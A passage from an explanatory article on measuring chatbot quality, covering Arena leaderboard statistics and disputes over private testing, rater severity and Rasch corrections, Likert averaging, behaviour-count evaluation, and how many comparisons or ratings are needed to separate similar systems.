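A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 20 points to 53%. Most gaps at the top of the leaderboard are 20 points or less. The table applies the formula to Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over six other models on November 22, 2026.

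| Rival | Rival's score | Carbon's lead | Carbon's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 46 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

These win rates count a tie as half a win, so 53% might mean 53 wins and 47 losses in 100 votes, or 33 wins, 27 losses and 40 ties. Either way, a user who switched from the fifth model to the first would seldom notice. Arena recommends MiMo-V2.6-Pro for daily use because it offers "near-frontier performance" at a tenth of the leader's price. Its expected win rate against the leader is 43%, but the scores can't show whether the leader is worth ten times the price.

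Some of the gaps in score may not exist. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on one week's ranking, notes that the 7 points between first and second place are within the confidence interval, the range in which the true score probably lies. Arena therefore gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals are entirely above its own. Arena considers two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap.

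For example, if A's interval is 1,519 to 1,535, B's is 1,514 to 1,526 and C's is 1,500 to 1,510, then A and B could each be first or second, and C is third. The order alone doesn't show which of these places are settled.

### The prompts, the voters and the rivals

A score's confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which votes were collected. The score also depends on who votes and what they ask, and the interval doesn't account for changes in either.

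A chatbot's overall rank depends partly on the mix of prompts. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of comparisons with B on programming questions and 45% on everything else. If a quarter of the prompts are about programming, A wins 49% overall and ranks second. If half are, A wins 52.5% and ranks first, though neither chatbot has changed. Arena's mix of prompts does change. In January 2024, 77% of its conversations were in English, but by mid-2025 the share was only slightly over half. LMArena also found that the proportion of programming questions and difficult prompts had grown substantially. By then about a quarter of prompts involved programming and 7% involved mathematics, a mix that is unlikely to match any particular reader's needs. Arena also publishes rankings by subject, which are a better starting point for a programmer or a novelist.

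The design of the website also affects scores. In May 2025 LMArena launched a new version that let users continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that were given the winning reply as part of the conversation. When LMArena included the votes from these later rounds, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The Gemini models did better when the earlier replies had come from other Gemini models, so their scores partly reflected how well they continued a conversation containing another model's replies.

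A chatbot's score may depend on which opponents it faced, because real chatbots may do unusually well against some and badly against others. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the score would be the same whoever the chatbot faced. Arena met this problem in December 2023, when it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one. The March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which surprised Chiang and colleagues because the June version was supposed to be an update. Users may have preferred the older version, but Arena had retired it in June, so it had never faced the models that arrived afterwards, and the voters and their prompts might also have changed. Arena put the March version back to find out, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. It still ranks above the June version on the November 2026 list, at 307th to 318th.

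### Scores from different years

Arena has released the history of its leaderboards and reports that the average score of the top five chat models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later. Taken literally, this gap of almost 500 points means the later models would win about 95% of comparisons with the earlier ones.

Hardly anyone has made those comparisons directly. The direction of the preference is not in doubt, but the 95% is extrapolated from a chain of comparisons in which each generation of models beat the one before. The extrapolation assumes that the odds multiply along the chain, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

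An anchor makes scores from different dates easier to compare, but it can also mislead. Suppose voters come to care more about neat formatting, and Mixtral formats badly. Mixtral would lose more often, but its score is fixed at 1,114, so every other model's score would rise although no model had improved. Changes in method have similar effects. Arena has changed its filters, its weights and the kinds of votes it counts, so a score copied down in 2024 and one from today come from different calculations. It is safer to compare an old model with a new one on the same day's list, where both scores at least come from the same calculation.

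### Disputes about the ranking

The best-known criticism came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and argued that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score ends up with an inflated score. They also objected that a few large companies received far more of Arena's voting data than everyone else, which companies can use to train their models to please Arena's voters.

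Private testing could inflate a model's score through chance. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tests 27 identical models, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. With 4,000 votes each, the excess falls to 11 points. If the models differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and choosing the best one is good product development.

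Arena itself estimated the advantage at about 11 points. That is trivial for users, since it raises a win rate from 50% to 51.6%. But on the November 2026 leaderboard, 11 more points would move the fifth-ranked model up to third, and companies advertise their rank. Both sides can therefore be right about the size of the effect and still disagree about whether it matters.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any developer. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as companies like OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical one, because a rule open to everyone still helps developers that can afford to build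 27 variants the most.

Arena still allows private variants, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and still gives developers conversation data from the tests. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the release. This does not address the unequal data developers receive, but it is the right remedy for lucky scores, provided that the new votes replace the old ones in the calculation rather than adding to them, because the luck of the first votes does not carry over to new ones.

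Another criticism is that a few votes can change the leader. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most affected the order and found that removing about 0.003% of all votes, a handful out of some 57,000, could put a different model first. The result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a site has 50,000 votes, of which 500 compare the top two models, and the leader has won 251 of those. If only those 500 votes affected the order of the two, deleting three of the leader's wins, or 0.006% of all votes, would put the other model first. Deleting three of the 50,000 votes at random would almost never do so. The finding does show that a few careless or dishonest votes in the right place could decide a close race, so first place deserves little weight when the lead is small.

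Arena could fix these faults by giving every developer the same data, basing each published score only on votes cast after release, screening voters more strictly and reporting models with close scores as tied. More votes would also help to separate models that really differ. But no number of honest votes would show whether any of the models is good enough, and Arena could not change that by running its site differently.

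Publishers can at least tell readers what a leaderboard's scores measure. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, where users compare two anonymous models, mostly in French. It presents the leaderboard as a record of its users' preferences, not as an official recommendation or a test of whether the answers are true. IT之家 attaches a similar note to its weekly reports on Arena. It also warns readers not to compare scores between Arena's leaderboards, because a 1,500 for chat and a 1,500 for web design come from separate sets of votes.

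## What does an absolute rating measure, and how far can it be trusted?

We can conclude from an absolute rating that a chatbot is good enough only if we assume that other raters would have given it about the same score and that the score measures something users need.

### A worked example: HELM Instruct

Zhang and colleagues designed HELM Instruct to provide the absolute ratings that Arena lacks. A rater reads one instruction and one chatbot's response, then answers five multiple-choice questions about the response's helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each question has five separately worded options, scored from 1 to 5.

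Four chatbots from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command) responded to instructions from seven collections. Two groups of people rated the responses, one recruited through Mechanical Turk and the other through the data company Scale AI. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered the same rating questions. To join the Mechanical Turk group, workers had to come within one point of the researchers' scores more than 85% of the time on 17 test examples. This test keeps out careless workers, but a strict worker who always scored one point too low would pass.

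GPT-4 got the highest score most often, in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and rater group, while Claude v1.3 led on understandability and harmlessness, often narrowly. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so these results are out of date. But the evaluation also showed which qualities the models had in common, which no ranking of the four could have shown. All the rater groups scored many of the models close to the maximum for understandability, and the models scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness. A developer would learn from this that the models needed little more work on clarity but did need work on cutting padding.

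The raters often disagreed about single responses, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.72 between pairs of rater groups. They agreed more closely on the average scores for each collection. GPT-4's correlation with the Mechanical Turk workers rose from 0.66 for single responses to 0.85 for averages, and its correlation with the Scale workers rose from 0.56 to 0.90.

Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even when the raters disagree about the level. If one rater gives three responses 5, 4 and 3 and the other gives them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 1, although the scores are always two points apart. In HELM Instruct, the model raters were stricter than people on helpfulness and conciseness but more lenient on understandability, where they gave most responses a 5. A chatbot's distance from the maximum score therefore depended on who rated it.

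### Strict and lenient raters

If chatbots A and B are equally good, but a lenient rater gives A a 5 and a strict rater gives B a 3, A will look better. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) use "severity" for a rater's tendency to score strictly or leniently, and "centrality" for the tendency to use only the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

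If researchers assign raters to chatbots at random, strict raters lower every chatbot's average by about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the averages depend on who the raters are. In the first Alexa Prize, more than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges and talked to the same socialbots as the public. According to *Conversational AI*, their average rating was 20% lower than the public's, although they ranked the socialbots in nearly the same order. With a gap of that size, a socialbot that earned 4.5 stars from the public would get 3.6 from the employees, which is below the prize's four-star standard.

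These employees were volunteers, though other researchers have called them experts. Amazon asked them how coherent and engaging the conversation was, while the public said how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again. The difference in questions may account for part of the gap.

Members of the public also differed a great deal among themselves. Venkatesh and colleagues report that their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. The maximum on a scale from 1 to 5 is 2, which occurs when half the ratings are 1 and half are 5. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between good and bad conversations, but not all of it. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) compares expert ratings with users' ratings of 100 conversations from a later Alexa Prize. Agreement on overall quality was so low that Finch and Choi treated their other findings as preliminary.

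Educational testers have long had to deal with strict and lenient examiners, and some AI researchers have borrowed their standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the severity of the rater and τₖ the difficulty of getting from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Suppose θ − δ − τ₅ is 1 for some output. A rater with severity 0 is then about 2.7 times as likely to give it a 5 as a 4, while a rater with severity 1 is equally likely to give either. A computer can estimate all these quantities together if the raters have scored some of the same outputs. Otherwise it cannot distinguish a strict rater from one who was given bad outputs.

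Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to the scores that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Several raters were consistently lenient, and one was both strict and reluctant to leave the middle of the scale. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of all the other sources, including the people who wrote summaries. The new order is less certain than the differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of the model covering all the sources, so they fitted it to each source separately, and the corrected scores may not share the same zero. They present the work as a proof of concept.

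The correction also can't detect leniency that all the raters share. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences count, and generous raters can give poor summaries the same scores that strict raters would give good ones. A corrected score estimates what the average rater in the group would think.

Ratings from language models need correcting too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from people in severity and in how they used the scale. A single severity estimate for each rater may not be enough, since the model raters in HELM Instruct were lenient on one criterion and strict on others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the Rasch model separately to human raters and language models, so each group has its own estimates of how hard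 the criteria are.

### What the rater saw before

Raters who see one output at a time still remember the ones before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the effect on translations that workers had rated with a 100-point slider. They fitted the equation

score = *a* + *b* × previous score + *c* × quality

and used the average score from at least 15 careful workers as the measure of quality. If the previous translation had no influence, *b* would be zero. For careful workers it was 0.030, which is small but statistically significant. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because the workers were getting used to the scale.

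Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, when they followed a high-scoring translation than when they followed a low-scoring one. For a worker whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is nearly 4 points out of 100. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order, so that these errors cancel out.

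Researchers cannot simply subtract the effect, because its direction varies. In the translation data, scores moved towards the previous score, but Mathur and colleagues found the opposite in two tasks with yes/no answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, that people's judgements changed with the order of the items.

Ratings can also drift between sessions. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective texts were and later scored them again, with different results. One of them noticed that a text seemed more objective after a run of very subjective ones. That is only one person's impression, but the order of the items may be one reason why Smith and colleagues' scores varied from day to day. Researchers can check for drift by including some of the same outputs in every session.

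Like WMT's equal shares, a random order protects the ranking of the chatbots better than the level of their ratings, because when most chatbots in a study are very poor, a mediocre answer will usually follow a very poor one.

### Crowding at the top, and the wording of the question

Users often give high ratings. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) reports that users rated 3,608 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave 44% of them a 5. An expert reread 50 of these and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because any disagreement with a 5 had to lower the score. To show that users were too generous, the expert would also have had to reread conversations with low ratings. But even if every 5 was deserved, having so many ratings at the top of the scale hides later improvements.

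Most of the 15 people who rated news summaries also favoured the top score, a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that this may be because the summaries were good or because the raters couldn't tell the levels apart. Pairs of raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but this is limited evidence that they judged accuracy reliably, since two people who nearly always give a 7 will usually agree.

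The wording and layout of questions also affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements and whether it should "allow" them. When people answered questions about hate speech and offensive language in tweets on the same screen, they found hate speech in 41.3% of the tweets, and the results changed significantly when the two questions were on separate screens. Survey researchers have found questions about opinions more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts, so "Does the answer give the right boiling time?" should produce steadier results than "How good is the answer?"

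### Averaging ordinal scores

Unequal steps on a Likert scale are not the only reason why an average can mislead. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that averages can go wrong even when the steps are equal. Suppose a rater judges quality exactly, but has to round up to a whole number:

| | True quality of two answers | True average | Ratings | Average rating |
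|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot B | 2.1, 3.1 | 2.6 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |

Rounding adds nothing to A's average and 0.9 to B's, which is more than A's real lead of 0.4, so the worse chatbot gets the higher average. This reversal happens whenever rounding adds more to the worse system's average than to the better one's, and the difference is larger than the real gap in quality. Rounding up never adds a full point, so two systems whose true averages are at least a point apart stay in the right order, but many new systems are only slightly better than the old ones. A reversal is less likely when each chatbot's answers vary widely in quality, because rounding then adds about half a point to both averages.

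A slider from 0 to 100 almost eliminates the rounding, but raters can still use the scale differently. One might score everything between 0 and 10 and another everything between 90 and 100. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, averaging across raters is justified if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same scores. In translation, a correct output and a wrong one can mark the two ends of the scale, but open conversation has no single best reply to mark the top.

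Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings in practice by asking 90 people to read stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human authors. The readers rated the stories on a five-point scale and estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, and the human authors to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The estimates matched all five expectations, but the ratings matched only two.

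This is less damaging to ratings than it sounds. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, though two of the gaps were not statistically significant. The remaining mismatch was that readers rated the largest model's stories above the human-written ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider this probably wrong, because an earlier study had found that people couldn't tell the two apart. But readers may prefer one set of stories even if they can't tell which set a model wrote. The alternative they propose is a comparison, so it can't show whether any of the stories is good.

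One reply to the objection is to treat scores as ordered categories, as the Rasch model does. It gives each step its own difficulty τₖ, so the steps need not be equal. A simpler solution is to report the share of ratings at or above each point. If A has a larger share than B at every point from 2 to 5, A is better however unequal the steps are. If A leads at some points and B at others, the result depends on how much each step is worth, which can't be calculated from the ratings alone.

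### Repeatable ratings of live conversations

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) showed that ratings of chatbots can be highly repeatable. The study adapted the slider method that WMT used for translations. Each worker chatted with six chatbots in random order, sending at least ten messages to each. After each conversation, the worker used a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

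Ji and colleagues made one of the six chatbots bad on purpose. It replied with random lines from other conversations, with some of the words replaced. They discarded the ratings of any worker who didn't score this chatbot significantly lower than the other five. This catches people who give everything 100, whom a test made up only of good conversations would miss.

Ji and colleagues ran the evaluation twice on the same ten chatbots. Each run used about 250 workers and cost less than $250; 173 workers passed the test in the first run and 139 in the second. The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. Individual workers agreed much less, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7, so most of the reliability came from averaging.

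The correlation would have been just as high if every score in the second run had been 20 points lower, but the level of the scores was also fairly stable. Ji and colleagues' raw scores average 39.4 out of 100 across the ten chatbots in the first run and 41.9 in the second, and no chatbot's score changed by more than seven points. However, both runs used the same questions and recruited workers in the same way. The Alexa Prize results suggest that different people and a different question could have changed the level much more.

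### How standardization removes the level

To correct for strict and lenient workers, Ji and colleagues standardized each worker's scores, as WMT did. Suppose one worker gives three chatbots 80, 70 and 60. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 8.16, so the first chatbot's standardized score is (80 − 70) / 8.16 = 1.22. Another worker gives 30, 20 and 10:

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Third chatbot |
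|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's raw scores | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Standardized | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Another worker's raw scores | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Standardized | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

If both workers talked to the same three chatbots, the second worker is stricter, and standardization rightly removes the difference. If they talked to different chatbots, the second worker's three may really be much worse, and standardization removes that difference too. The standardized scores don't distinguish these cases, so they rank the chatbots even though the researchers collected ratings.

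Readers need raw scores as well as standardized ones to judge whether people thought a chatbot's conversations were good. In Ji and colleagues' main results, the best chatbot has a standardized score of +0.53. Its raw score, which they give in an appendix, was 52 out of 100, barely past the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing that the conversation had been good. The worst chatbot's raw score was 29.

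Readers don't always get the raw averages. Graham, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat*, used the same method for a competition between seven chatbots. Their results table gives only standardized scores, from +0.28 for the winner to −0.17 for the last. A reader can see which chatbot won, but not whether people enjoyed talking to it. Graham and colleagues released the data, so others can calculate the raw averages.

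Raw averages would also help explain why only about 18% of the workers passed the test with the bad chatbot, compared with 56% and 70% in the earlier study. If the competing chatbots were hardly better than the bad one, even attentive workers would have failed, though many workers may also have been careless.

### When does 4.2 mean "useful"?

A raw average still doesn't show whether a chatbot is fit to use. Suppose two chatbots each average 4.2 out of 5 for their cooking advice. The first received a 4 for 80% of its answers and a 5 for the rest, while the second received a 5 for 80% and a 1 for the rest. If a 1 means advice that would make somebody ill, only the first chatbot is fit to use. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar point about offensive output, which can make a system unusable however good its other replies are.

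What a rating measures also depends on how the scale defines each score. If a 4 is labelled "good", it shows that the rater was pleased. If a 4 means "a cook who follows this answer will get a soft yolk", the share of answers rated 4 or higher is the raters' estimate of how often the chatbot is useful. The raters could be wrong, but someone can check their ratings by cooking eggs as the answers describe.

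The people who rated news summaries had a rubric of this kind for accuracy. A summary with any claim that was not in the article could get at most a 5, and a 7 meant that nothing in it was wrong or misleading. The share of 7s therefore has a definite meaning that an average of 6.2 lacks, because it is how often the raters found no mistake.

Ji and colleagues label only the ends of their slider, because words such as "poor" and "good" are not exact opposites and labels meant to be neutral have meanings of their own. This is sensible for ranking chatbots, where the scores only have to be consistent, but as a result a 52 means no more than "slightly more agreement than disagreement".

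### Counting specific behaviours

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by asking raters what a chatbot did instead of how good it was. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch et al., 2022) presents one such method, ABC-Eval. Raters label each of the chatbot's messages yes or no for 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user, contradicting itself or getting a fact wrong. The score for each behaviour is the percentage of messages that show it.

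Finch and colleagues had students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots, then paid other people to evaluate the conversations using ABC-Eval, Likert ratings and comparisons. Before using ABC-Eval, raters practised on three prepared conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes in each, and could start only if they made few mistakes on the last one. Raters agreed with each other more on most of the ABC-Eval behaviours than on most of the Likert ratings or comparisons, perhaps partly because of this training.

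The chatbots' messages were nearly always understandable, but 15–20% of them went against common sense and about 10% ignored what the user had just said. The conversations had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot, so a user would typically see two or three failures of common sense. Today's chatbots are far better, but the percentages are still easy to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' question about how often a model makes things up can also be answered with a percentage. Raters found false facts in less than 1% of the messages from Blender2, one of the four chatbots.

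Someone still has to decide what percentage is acceptable, and a yes/no label doesn't distinguish a harmless slip from a dangerous one. ABC-Eval is also slow, with the final set of labels taking a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for eight Likert ratings of the whole conversation. Finch and colleagues therefore consider Likert ratings of whole conversations possibly the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

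They also checked which behaviours predicted the overall quality ratings from the students who had talked with the chatbots. Failures of common sense were among the strongest predictors, as were several labels for empathy, relevance and consistency. Labels for correct and incorrect facts predicted the ratings poorly. Factual errors may have been too rare to affect many conversations, or the students may not have noticed them. Either way, a high overall rating from these students was little evidence that a chatbot's factual claims were correct.

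## Which protocol tells similar systems apart with less work?

Researchers often say that people compare more reliably than they score. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual reason, that choosing the better of two responses is a simpler mental task than scoring one. Smith and colleagues cite a 2005 psychology paper, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, by Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater. It tries to explain experiments in which people hear tones one at a time, for example, and try to identify each by its number in a set. They make many mistakes, even with tones they could easily tell apart in a direct comparison. Stewart, Brown and Chater propose that people have no lasting internal scale for tones and judge each one by how it differs from the one before.

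Chatbot replies differ in many more ways than tones do, and they take much longer to read than a tone takes to hear. The claim therefore needs testing on chatbots, with the judges' time measured as well as their mistakes.

### Four related chatbots

Smith and colleagues ran such a test on BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI lab. Judges compared and rated at the level of the turn and of the whole conversation, and in a fifth protocol they compared logs in which each chatbot talked to itself. The full BlenderBot faced three close relatives:

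- In the length pair, the rival was the same model without a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
- In the size pair, the rival had 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion.
- In the fine-tuning pair, the rival had learned only from Reddit posts, without further training on conversations.

Smith and colleagues expected the full BlenderBot to be better each time, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive protocol. To get win rates from ratings, they repeatedly drew ratings of both chatbots at random and counted how often the full BlenderBot's was higher. When the question was which chatbot the judge would prefer for a long conversation, its win rates were:

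| Protocol | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparison of whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparison of chatbots' conversations with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating of each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating at the end of the chat | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Comparison was clearly more sensitive for the pair that differed in length. Judges who see two conversations side by side easily notice that one speaker says more, while a judge who chats with only one of the two systems has no other replies to compare. Workers who preferred the full BlenderBot often used words like "detailed" and "longer" in their reasons.

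For the fine-tuning pair, comparison at each turn did best by a wide margin, but comparing whole conversations did no better than rating them. When the question was which speaker sounded more human, comparing whole conversations did much worse than rating them, with 54% against 73%. Comparison alone therefore doesn't explain the 93%. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone who sees it mid-conversation next to a sensible alternative, and easier to miss in a log.

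The 93% is also partly due to how Smith and colleagues counted votes. The full BlenderBot won more of turns 2 to 6 than its rival in 93% of conversations, but it won 82% of those turns taken singly. If it had an 82% chance of winning each of five independent votes, it would win the majority 96% of the time, so pooling the votes is enough to explain the increase. Smith and colleagues left out the first turn, where the full BlenderBot won only 26% of preference votes against the small version, perhaps because it was less likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello". They could choose the turns and the counting rule that separated the chatbots best because they already had a view about which was better, but a researcher comparing two new chatbots can't choose a rule that way.

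In the size pair, ratings led by 60% to 56%, a difference too small to mean much. With about 68 end-of-chat ratings for each chatbot, the 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Ratings also led by 5 points on each of the other two questions, but the same workers answered all three, so this is not independent confirmation.

Which protocol took less work depended on the number of questions. Collecting comparisons for one pair of chatbots on one question took an average of 5.7 hours of work at the turn level and 6.0 hours at the conversation level. Ratings took 4.4 hours per chatbot, or 8.8 hours for a pair, but this covered all three questions at both levels. Comparisons would have taken less time than ratings for one question, but about twice as long for three (17 hours at the turn level or 18 at the conversation level).

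Comparisons were more repeatable than ratings. Smith and colleagues divided the judgements into blocks of 45 minutes' work and calculated how much the win rate varied between blocks. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for comparisons of chatbots' conversations with themselves (self-chats), 8 to 11 for comparisons at each turn, and 14 to 16 for end-of-chat ratings. Random error shrinks with the square root of the time spent, so the ratings would have needed between two and seven times as much work to be as steady as the self-chat comparisons. The majority rule that produced the 93% made comparisons at each turn less steady, with a standard deviation of 13 to 24 points. Ratings can still be repeatable if there are enough of them, as in Ji and colleagues' two runs.

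In *Comparing Likert Scale and Pairwise Comparison for Human Evaluation in Rapport-Building Dialogue Systems* (2024), Baihaqi, García Contreras and colleagues tried both protocols on four versions of a conversational robot. They found comparison faster, more reliable and less variable than rating. But only six people took part, so a few unusual participants could have decided the result.

### How many judgements are enough?

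According to *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), whether a study will detect a difference depends on the size of the difference, the variability of the judgements and the number of judgements. The paper suggests that most evaluations of machine translation have been too small.

Suppose chatbot A would win 55% of comparisons with B if everybody voted. A researcher wants an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, which is called 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If *p* is the true win rate, the number of comparisons needed is about

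*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% threshold and 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the formula gives ((0.98 + 0.418) / 0.05)², or about 780 comparisons.

To find the matching number of ratings, we can use Thurstone's model, with σ as the standard deviation of a judge's impressions of one chatbot's replies, and assume that a judge who rates a reply reports the impression as a number. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, and A wins 55% of the time if its typical quality is higher than B's by *d* = 0.178σ. The number of ratings needed for each chatbot is

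*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

or about 500. Smaller differences require far more judgements under either protocol:

| A's true win rate | Comparisons needed | Ratings needed per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 29 |
| 60% | 190 | 120 |
| 55% | 780 | 500 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 12,500 |

Based on the scores in Arena's November 2026 list, the first model's expected win rate against the fifth is 53%. A laboratory study with 100 judges would probably not detect a difference that small.

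If the better system wins 55% of comparisons, the researcher needs 780 comparisons or 1,000 ratings to tell the two systems apart. Judges read two replies per comparison, so the comparisons require reading 1,560 replies and the ratings 1,000. Comparisons need more reading because a vote records which reply was better but not by how much. If judges could report the exact difference between their two impressions, 500 pairs would be enough. Recording only which reply was better increases the number of pairs by 57%, a factor of π/2.

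When replies are long, reading is probably most of the work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), judges took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers to a difficult question, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked. A simple vote therefore saves little time once a judge has read both answers, although comparing the answers together means the judge reads the question only once.

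### Where comparison can gain

The calculation assumed that the two protocols are equally noisy, but comparisons can be less noisy. Some prompts are hard for every chatbot, and some judges are strict with all of them. These differences increase the spread of the ratings, but they largely cancel out in a comparison because the same judge sees two replies to the same prompt.

Suppose these two things account for half the variance of the ratings. When they cancel in a comparison, the same difference in quality gives A a win rate of 57% instead of 55%, and the researcher needs about 390 comparisons. The judges then read 780 replies, fewer than the 1,000 needed for ratings. In this model, comparisons require less reading whenever more than about 36% of the variance cancels.

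Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) report direct evidence of this kind of cancelling in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. They had professional translators judge ten pairs of systems of similar quality under three protocols. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two was better and by how much. Translations of the same sentence often share a mistake, and a judge who marks it in only one of them creates a false difference between the systems. From Chinese to English, the translators marked shared mistakes consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% of the time when they saw two. From English to German, consistency rose from 45% to 79%.

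The plain comparison took about a third less work than marking errors in single translations. It also separated eight of the ten pairs of systems at the 5% level, while each method of marking errors separated six. It missed one difference that both error-marking methods found, between two English-to-German systems, partly because the translators often called a tie. The timing may also have affected the results, because the translators marked the single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024.

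But ratings can cancel the same noise if each judge rates both chatbots' replies to the same prompt. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the effects of the prompt's difficulty and the judge's strictness. In the example above, 250 such pairs of ratings would be enough, and the judges would read only 500 replies. In theory, then, a careful researcher should never prefer comparisons, because the ratings show both which reply in each pair is better and by how much.

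### Comparing directly and subtracting scores

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) identified the weak point in this argument, which is the assumption that people make the same errors when they compare two things as when they score each one. The researchers ran seven experiments, each with 100 Mechanical Turk workers randomly assigned to either compare or score. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher score. The table uses the revised figures from a later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

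| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
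| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

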